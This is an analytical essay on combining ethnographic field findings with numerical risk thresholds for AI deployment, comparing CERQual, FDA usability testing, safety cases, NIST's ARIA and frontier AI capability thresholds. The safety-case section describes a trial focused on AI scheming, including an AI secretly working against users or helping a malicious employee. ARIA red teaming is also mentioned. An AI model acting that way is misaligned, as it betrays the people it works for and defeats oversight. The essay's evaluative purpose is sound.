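Five existing procedures combine field findings with numerical risk thresholds. Health guideline panels grade their confidence in qualitative findings. Medical device companies watch about 15 users and investigate each serious error. Engineers write safety cases, in which one field finding can invalidate an argument. Two American programmes convert people's experiences with AI into scores. The companies that build the most capable models set capability thresholds and sometimes ask their own staff whether a model has crossed one.

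### How a finding can bear on a threshold

Suppose a welfare agency has piloted a benefits chatbot and wants to introduce it in every office. The agency will accept a serious error, one that could cost a claimant money, in at most 1% of conversations. Its experts read 2,000 randomly chosen transcripts and found serious errors in eight, or 0.4%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2% to 0.8%, so the chatbot passes.

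An ethnographer then spends six weeks at one pilot office, chosen because advisers there had complained. The ethnographer watches 25 people with irregular earnings use the chatbot and talks to them afterwards. Three of them ask the chatbot whether they need to report their hours. It correctly explains the rule for people on fixed wages, and all three wrongly conclude that they have nothing to report. One later loses a month's payment. Before the pilot, advisers had prevented this mistake by asking people what kind of work they did.

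This finding could affect the agency's decision in four ways.

- **It adds a missing route to harm.** Nobody at the agency had considered that a correct answer could mislead someone to whom it did not apply.
- **It changes an estimate.** Three of 25 is 12%. If one user in ten has irregular earnings, such misunderstandings would affect 1.2% of all conversations and bring the total to 1.6%. But the confidence interval for three of 25 runs from about 2.5% to 31%, so the total could be anywhere from 0.7% to 3.5%. An office with complaints may also be worse than the others.
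- **It narrows the approved use.** The agency could send people with irregular earnings to an adviser. If it reached 80% of them, the estimated total would fall from 1.6% to 0.64%.
- **It shows that the measured stand-in has come apart from the risk.** The agency wants to prevent claimants from losing money, but its experts measured errors in transcripts. They would have marked all three of these transcripts as correct, because the chatbot answered the question each person typed. Reading another 20,000 transcripts would not help.

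### Grading confidence in health guidelines

*Using Qualitative Evidence in Decision Making for Health and Social Interventions* (Lewin, Glenton and colleagues, 2015) describes a procedure called GRADE-CERQual, or CERQual. Reviewers start from a finding in a systematic review of qualitative studies, which can include ethnographies, and then consider four components.

| Component | What reviewers ask | Example of a concern |
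|---|---|---|
| Methodological limitations | Did the studies have problems in design or conduct? | Teenagers may not talk frankly about risky behaviour in a focus group |
| Relevance | Do the studies match the setting and people in question? | The question is about swine flu, but the studies are about bird flu |
| Coherence | Does the finding fit the data and explain the patterns in them? | Some studies point the other way and nobody can say why |
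| Adequacy | Are the data rich and plentiful enough? | The finding comes from two short interview studies |

Reviewers usually start by assuming high confidence in a finding and lower it to moderate, low or very low if they have concerns, as *Retention in trials* did in a review of why people drop out of clinical trials. They publish the rating with a written explanation. A weakness can lower confidence in one finding but not another. For example, focus groups may be a poor way to learn about teenagers' risky behaviour but a good way to learn what they think of sex education. Adequacy includes how rich the data are, so a few detailed studies can outweigh many thin ones.

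CERQual began in 2010 as a tool for the World Health Organization (WHO). A panel was writing a guideline, published in 2012, on which tasks in maternal and newborn care health workers with less training could take on. The panel used reviews of qualitative research because surveys of effectiveness did not show whether those workers and their patients would accept the change. Its technical team needed a consistent way to report doubts about those reviews.

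Reviewers have recently applied CERQual to AI in health care. *Exploring Clinician Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Primary Care* (2026) gives high confidence to the finding, from eight studies, that clinicians see AI as an assistant that could relieve them of some tasks. It gives low confidence to the finding, from two studies, that AI may harm relations between clinicians and patients, mainly because the data were inadequate. A warning about harm can therefore get a low rating simply because few studies have examined it.

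A high rating is also easy to misread. *Nurses’ Attitudes and Experiences With Generative AI in Clinical Practice* (2026), a review of 13 studies, explains that high confidence means a finding is very likely to be a reasonable representation of whatever the researchers studied, which in these reviews is mostly opinion. *Stakeholder Perspectives on the Integration of AI in Diabetes Care* (2026) reports with high confidence that people expect AI to reduce congestion in clinics. A manager who skims the ratings could take this as strong evidence that AI does reduce congestion.

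CERQual's ratings can't be compared with a numerical limit, which is its main weakness for deployment decisions. "Moderate confidence" could apply to a harm that affects half of all users or to one that affects a single user in 10,000. Lewin and colleagues also say that CERQual is not meant for appraising a single study, so it does not suit a manager who has only one field report. They found only one small study on whether researchers selectively publish qualitative findings. This gap matters for AI because companies can keep their own fieldwork private.

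### Fifteen users and the cause of each error

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a procedure that works with small samples and does not depend on an error rate. In its 2016 guidance on human factors in medical devices, the agency asks companies to identify critical tasks, meaning those where a mistake could cause serious harm. The company then recruits at least 15 people from each group of users, such as 15 nurses and 15 patients. Participants use the finished device in realistic simulated conditions while observers record every error and close call. Afterwards the observers ask each participant what went wrong.

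The company has to trace each error on a critical task to its cause and decide whether a better design could prevent it. If one nurse in 15 misreads a dose because two digits look alike, the company cannot dismiss the mistake by citing a 93% success rate, because every other nurse will see the same digits. The company then reports why each error happened, what it changed and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. Significant changes require another test.

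Fifteen users are enough to find common problems. A test with 15 people has a 79% chance of revealing a flaw that affects 10% of users, but only a 14% chance if the flaw affects 1%. The guidance cites an experiment in which groups of 15 found at least 90% of the known software problems, and 97% on average, but the known problems exclude any that no participant encountered. By the zero-event formula, 15 users without an error are still consistent with a true error rate of up to about 18%, so a test of this size cannot show that a device meets a 1% limit.

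Companies routinely run such tests for devices like infusion pumps and injectors. The guidance also recommends visiting people before the test to watch them use similar devices in their usual settings. An ethnographer who sees nurses silencing an alarm to let a patient sleep can get that task added to the test without estimating how often it happens.

An hour-long test can't show what nurses do after six months of false alarms. The company also decides what caused errors in the use of its own product, so it has a reason to blame careless users. AI is harder to test because a chatbot may answer the same question differently each time, while an infusion pump shows every nurse the same display. The company may not be able to reproduce a dangerous answer that one participant received, and the sixteenth participant may get a bad answer even if the first 15 got good ones.

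### A field finding as a defeater

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A defeater is a reason that, if not rebutted, invalidates a step in that argument. For example, a company might argue that false matches by a facial recognition system do little harm because officers check every match. The finding that officers in London accepted 14 of 30 wrong matches would be a defeater for that step, even without an estimate of the national rate of wrongful stops.

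*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) builds on Assurance 2.0, a method for writing safety cases. Users of the method check that the evidence supports an argument's claims, search for defeaters, and assess whatever doubt remains.

Barrett and colleagues worry that teams now write safety cases under time pressure, often with help from AI, and that a polished document no longer proves that anyone understands the system. They therefore ask the decision-maker to write down what they do and do not understand. For every gap, the decision-maker records whether the decision depends on it. If it does, they must fill the gap, justify relying on someone else's knowledge, or decline to go ahead.

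The statement also records unease. If something about the case feels wrong, the decision-maker looks for a cause, such as an untested assumption or an awkward fact that someone has smoothed over. The decision-maker then treats any remaining unease as a defeater, or records it as resolved if none remains. OpenAI had no such step when testers said that its April 2025 update felt slightly off.

A team of four spent 12 weeks trying the method on a fictional company, RobotCorp, whose robots share a workspace with people. Its chief executive wanted to use an AI coding agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5. The company required a very low risk of injury and less than $10 million in losses from faulty code. The team focused on scheming, in which an AI secretly works against the people using it.

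The team first tried to rely on a safety case that Google DeepMind had published for its own internal use of such models. That case excluded only severe harm, which Barrett and colleagues take to mean more than $1 billion, which is 100 times RobotCorp's limit. It also assumed oversight that exists inside Google but might not exist elsewhere. The team could not resolve either problem.

It responded by revising the plan so that only the product development team, rather than all of RobotCorp, would use the agent, with additional controls on the code. The decision also changed from whether to deploy the agent to whether to invest in better controls and more evidence. Comparing the case with British government advice on insider threats then exposed more gaps. For instance, nobody had considered that the AI might influence employees or help a malicious one.

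The trial shows how defeaters can narrow an approved use, but it is weak evidence that the method leads to better decisions. The company was imaginary, one of the paper's authors had developed the method, and the team had too little evidence about the new controls to assess them fully. The team also designed tests of a decision-maker's understanding but did not try them on anyone.

A company can also revise a safety case too easily in response to a defeater. Barrett and colleagues tell reviewers to ask whether a case holds only because someone has narrowed the system's boundary. A company that responds to every bad finding by excluding the affected use from its safety claim may end up with a flawless argument about a use that few people keep to. To show that people do keep to the narrower use, the company has to monitor how they use the system.

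### FRAME's plans for comparable indicators

Ethnographers' accounts of different offices are hard to compare. The Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME), based at Virginia State University, aims to make them comparable. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026) divides evidence into three layers.

- Abstract knowledge is about what a model can do in principle, and comes from benchmarks and similar tests.
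- Contextual knowledge is about what happened in a particular setting, and comes from pilots, audits and incident reports. Most field findings belong here.
- Systematic knowledge is about patterns across many organisations over time, and comes from long-term studies at many sites.

For example, benchmarks might lead a company to expect generative AI to raise productivity, but observers in one workplace study found that employees were handling more tasks at once and their work was more fragmented. Only the third layer could show whether this is typical.

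FRAME plans to produce that layer in a "testing sandbox". Thousands of people would carry out realistic tasks with an AI system from their own computers, then report how they phrased their requests, where they became confused and when they gave up. Software would log whether they ignored or overrode the AI. Scripted chatbot sessions would run the same tasks automatically, and people and a language model would score all the results with the same scheme. Differences between the scripted and human sessions would show what automated testing misses.

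A "metrics hub" would turn the results into six families of indicators: use of the system, patterns of work, differences between groups, signs of harm, value to the organisation, and wider social effects. Schwartz and Waters do not yet give formulas for any of them. They say members will publish each metric after validating it.

*Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) describes how an organisation would choose what to measure. The organisation asks staff and others affected what matters to them, defines each concern precisely, and links it to an observable indicator. Managers can then use the indicators to decide whether to launch, expand or retire a system. In the paper's example, a rail company is considering an AI tool for screening job applicants, and the question "Is this tool creating rework for my staff, or actually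 saving time?" becomes a measure of productivity.

These designs have not yet produced results. The sandbox would also leave out much of what ethnographers observe, because participants would report on themselves, at home, in simulated scenarios. FRAME would not enter organisations or use their internal data, though it could recruit nurses or civil servants for specialised panels. A civil servant doing a test task would not have people waiting in a queue or a manager counting rejected recommendations.

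### What ARIA's pilot measured

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has results from a programme with similar aims, which Schwartz and Waters helped to design. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports on a pilot in which five organisations submitted seven applications that had to discuss television series without spoilers, plan meals or plan trips.

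NIST tested AI applications in three ways. Model testing used fixed prompts. In red teaming, people tried to make an application break its rules. In field testing, people used an application for set tasks and then filled in a questionnaire, which makes it closer to a usability study than to ethnography.

*Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) combines the results in a "measurement tree". The leaves are individual answers and expert labels, converted to a scale from 0 to 10 on which higher scores mean more risk. Each level above summarises the one below, and the top score is the highest of the three test results.

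| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trip planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| Television summaries | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

The meal planner did worst overall because of a small set of scripted prompts, including requests to adapt hamburgers and hot dogs for a vegetarian, someone with a nut allergy and someone with coeliac disease. Field testers were fairly satisfied with it, and their own ratings gave an average risk of only 2.03. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that users may have missed faults that experts spotted, that the model may handle scripted prompts badly, or that the prompts may not resemble real meal planning. A buyer would need to know which explanation is correct, because an allergic user who fails to notice a dangerous recipe will also report being satisfied.

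A median can hide a single dangerous result. Greenberg and colleagues used medians for some of the field-testing scores. If 18 of 19 people got safe recipes and one got a recipe that could kill them, the median would be the same as if all 19 recipes had been safe.

The example trees draw on only 19 field testers, 51 red teamers and 196 sessions. NIST had expected field testing to involve many human interactions. A fault that none of the 19 field testers encountered could still affect up to 15% of users.

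Expert labels varied too. The appendices to the pilot report (NIST, 2025) give two sets of judgements on whether an application had broken its rules. In the set that NIST calls non-calibrated, 185 of 630 clear answers (29%) were "yes", compared with 49 of 267 (18%) in the calibrated set. The two sets may cover different conversations. Both include attempts to provoke violations, so neither figure is a violation rate for ordinary use.

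Greenberg and colleagues warn against using the scores to rank models, because the trees do not yet include uncertainty. NIST's *ARIA Program Overview* also says ARIA is not for oversight or certification. An agency that made "below 3 out of 10" a condition for launch would be using the scores in a way NIST did not intend. The overview scheduled a first full evaluation for spring 2025. In September 2026 NIST published a manual for organisations that want to plan their own evaluations of this kind.

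### Capability thresholds and staff surveys

In established risk management, an organisation decides how much risk is acceptable before it assesses a product. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes five stages: planning, identifying risks, analysing how likely and severe they are, comparing them with the agreed criteria, and reducing them. A field finding could add a new route to harm at the second stage, or give a reason to change an estimate of likelihood or severity at the third.

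Frontier AI developers' frameworks mostly set thresholds by what a model can do rather than how often it harms anyone. For example, the 2025 version of OpenAI's framework uses no percentage when it rates a model "High" in biology. The model gets that rating if it could meaningfully help someone with basic training to create a known biological or chemical threat. These thresholds use capability as a stand-in for risk, which also depends on who has access to the model, which safeguards work, and what people do with it.

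Fieldwork could show when that stand-in fails. Ziosi and colleagues point out that a frontier model's capabilities depend on prompts, tools and other software, and that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature. A developer might test one copy of a model on its own and find it below a threshold, while an observer sees engineers running ten copies that check each other's work. The engineers would be getting more out of the same model than the test did.

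Anthropic has used a modest form of qualitative evidence to judge one of these thresholds. Under its policy at the time, a model needed stronger safeguards if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. For Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, Anthropic surveyed 18 employees, mostly heavy users of its coding tool. None thought the model had crossed the threshold.

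By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had done so well on most of Anthropic's automated tests that the company could no longer use them to rule out that the model could replace an entry-level researcher. According to the system card, the report Anthropic publishes with a model, the company based its judgement mainly on a survey of 16 staff. None believed that the model could do this within three months, even with better supporting software.

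Asking people who use the model every day was reasonable, since they may notice failures that a benchmark misses. But 16 opinions are weak evidence for such a decision. Even if the 16 had been a random sample, up to 17% of similar employees could still have disagreed. The whole staff could also agree and be wrong, because the survey measured only what people believed about the model, and nobody watched it try to do the job.

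The process may also have favoured a "no". Anthropic contacted several respondents who had at first given more positive answers, and reported that they had been thinking of an easier threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. If it did not question the other respondents as closely, the follow-up could only move the total towards "no". All the respondents worked for a company that would face extra requirements if they said "yes".

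Observation would be a better basis for the decision. A researcher could follow several teams for a month and record which tasks they hand to the model and which they take back. Employees who say that the model cannot replace a junior colleague may already have stopped giving junior colleagues the tasks they now hand to the model. METR's staff inside Anthropic have enough access to look for this.

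### Three verdicts on one chatbot

The welfare agency could take its field report through CERQual, a safety case, or tests like those of FRAME and ARIA.

CERQual cannot properly grade a single report, so the agency would have to commission a review. Suppose the reviewers find one other study in which claimants misapplied correct advice. The finding would probably get a low rating, as a finding based on two studies did in the review of primary care. *Applying GRADE-CERQual to qualitative evidence synthesis findings*, the guidance on adequacy, tells reviewers to consider both the richness and the quantity of data, so a very detailed report might raise the rating a little. Either way, the rating would not show whether the chatbot exceeds its 1% limit. A manager who saw "low confidence" beside the measured 0.4% might well go ahead, mistaking weak evidence of harm for evidence that the harm is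 small.

A safety case for the chatbot would contain an argument like this.

1. Experts found serious errors in 0.4% of a random sample of transcripts.
2. If a transcript contains no serious error, the claimant came away correctly informed.
3. Fewer than 1% of conversations therefore leave a claimant seriously misinformed.

The field report refutes the second step. The conclusion could still be true, since the total might be only 0.7%, but the agency no longer has a good argument for it. It can either collect better evidence or narrow the claim to people on fixed wages. If it narrows the claim, it must show that people with irregular earnings actually reach an adviser. Small print telling them not to rely on the chatbot would not be enough.

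For tests in the style of FRAME and ARIA, the agency would need a new indicator, such as the share of people who, after using the chatbot, can correctly say what they must report. Suppose it tests 1,000 people, of whom 100 have irregular earnings. Seven of those 100 misunderstand their duties, as do four of the other 900. The verdict then depends on whether the agency uses the overall error rate of 1.1% or the 7% rate among people with irregular earnings.

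| Summary of the same 1,000 tests | Result | Verdict against a 1% limit |
|---|---|---|
| The median person | No misunderstanding | Pass |
| Everyone | 1.1% | Narrow fail |
| People on fixed wages | 0.4% | Pass |
| People with irregular earnings | 7% | Clear fail |

Even the 1.1% is uncertain, with a confidence interval from about 0.6% to 2.0%. FRAME's plan to report differences between groups would reveal the problem only if the agency had recorded how people earn their living, and it would have had no reason to do that without the ethnographer.

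The agency would therefore look for more studies under CERQual, stop the national launch in its current form under the safety case, and get a number close to the limit from the large test. The safety case is the most useful in the first week, because the agency can act on it before anyone knows how common the misunderstanding is. The agency could launch the chatbot for people on fixed wages and send everyone else to an adviser. It would use the action threshold, which compares the harm of stopping with the harm of continuing, to decide whether to keep the pilot running in the meantime for people with irregular earnings.

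If other errors account for 0.4% of conversations, misunderstandings among the tenth of users with irregular earnings must stay below 6% of their conversations to keep the total under 1%. The agency could then check this by interviewing 49 randomly chosen people from this group, which is far less work than running 1,000 tests. If all 49 understood what to report, the 95% upper limit on the rate of misunderstanding would be just under 6%. After three misunderstandings in 25, however, the agency should expect to find more, which would give it good grounds for keeping the exclusion.

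### What conversion strips out

Many ethnographers would object that these procedures discard what makes a field finding informative. In ARIA, if the four possible answers are spread evenly along the scale, a tester's disagreement that a recipe conflicted with their diet becomes a score of 3.33 out of 10. The score does not show whether the tester read the ingredients. In the rail company example, the question of whether a hiring tool shifts liability to frontline workers becomes "accountability", which omits who is worried and about whom.

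Reducing a field finding to a score can discard information that would change a decision. An agency can see from a score of 7% for claimants with irregular earnings that it has a problem. From the field report, it can also learn that advisers used to ask what kind of work people did, which suggests that an easy repair is to have the chatbot ask too. An agency that saw only the score might spend months retraining a model that had answered every question correctly.

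Holmes and colleagues recognise part of this danger when they warn about measures that look rigorous but drift away from what they are supposed to capture. They recommend writing down how the system is supposed to lead to the outcome, along with the assumptions involved. This helps if managers return to those notes when the number changes. Measurement trees offer a similar safeguard because a reader can trace the score at the top back to individual answers, although neither method can recover information that nobody recorded.

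Refusing to convert any field findings into numbers also has drawbacks. Lewin and colleagues argue that decision-makers will judge how far to trust qualitative findings anyway, and will do so haphazardly without a structure. A manager given a clear number and 40 pages of field notes is likely to use the number. The agency can keep most of what conversion would lose by attaching a short account of the mechanism to every indicator and letting the ethnographer comment on the indicator before anyone uses it. The ethnographer would have pointed out that checking transcripts cannot detect a claimant's misunderstanding.

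### Who can block a deployment

Managers tend to have the opposite worry, that if a single unresolved defeater can stop a launch, anyone who can think of one has a veto. Because no test can remove every doubt, a supplier's competitor, a union that opposes automation or a nervous colleague could keep asking for more tests and hold up a useful system indefinitely.

This objection is right about rules that let a concern alone block a release, and OpenAI's promise to block launches is vague enough to be read that way. But a person who raises a defeater must name the step in the argument that fails and give a reason others can check. "I don't trust the chatbot" would not meet this standard, but "Three people got a correct answer and still misunderstood what to report" would, and the agency can confirm it from transcripts, interviews and the letter stopping one person's payment.

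A more precise defeater also justifies blocking less of a deployment. The field report gives the agency no reason to keep the chatbot from people on fixed wages, so if the critic wants to stop the whole launch, they need evidence that the problem affects other groups too.

It helps to separate the right to start an investigation from the right to stop a launch. An agency could let any employee or outside researcher start an investigation, because checking a few transcripts takes an afternoon. Only a named official could hold the launch, for a fixed period, after stating what evidence would lift the hold. The hold would lapse at the end of that period unless the official gave new reasons to extend it. A critic with a weak case could then delay a launch by days, but not by months.

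The official could also abuse this power to dismiss defeaters that matter. In the method that Barrett and colleagues propose, the decision-maker judges whether a gap in their own understanding matters, so someone eager to launch can write that it does not. Barrett and colleagues also do not explain how a chief executive who relies on a technical director, who in turn relies on engineers, can show that this trust is justified. A rule against careless vetoes therefore needs a matching rule against careless dismissals. The official should have to record why they overruled a defeater, and someone who does not answer to them should review those reasons after a few months, when the agency can see which warnings came true.
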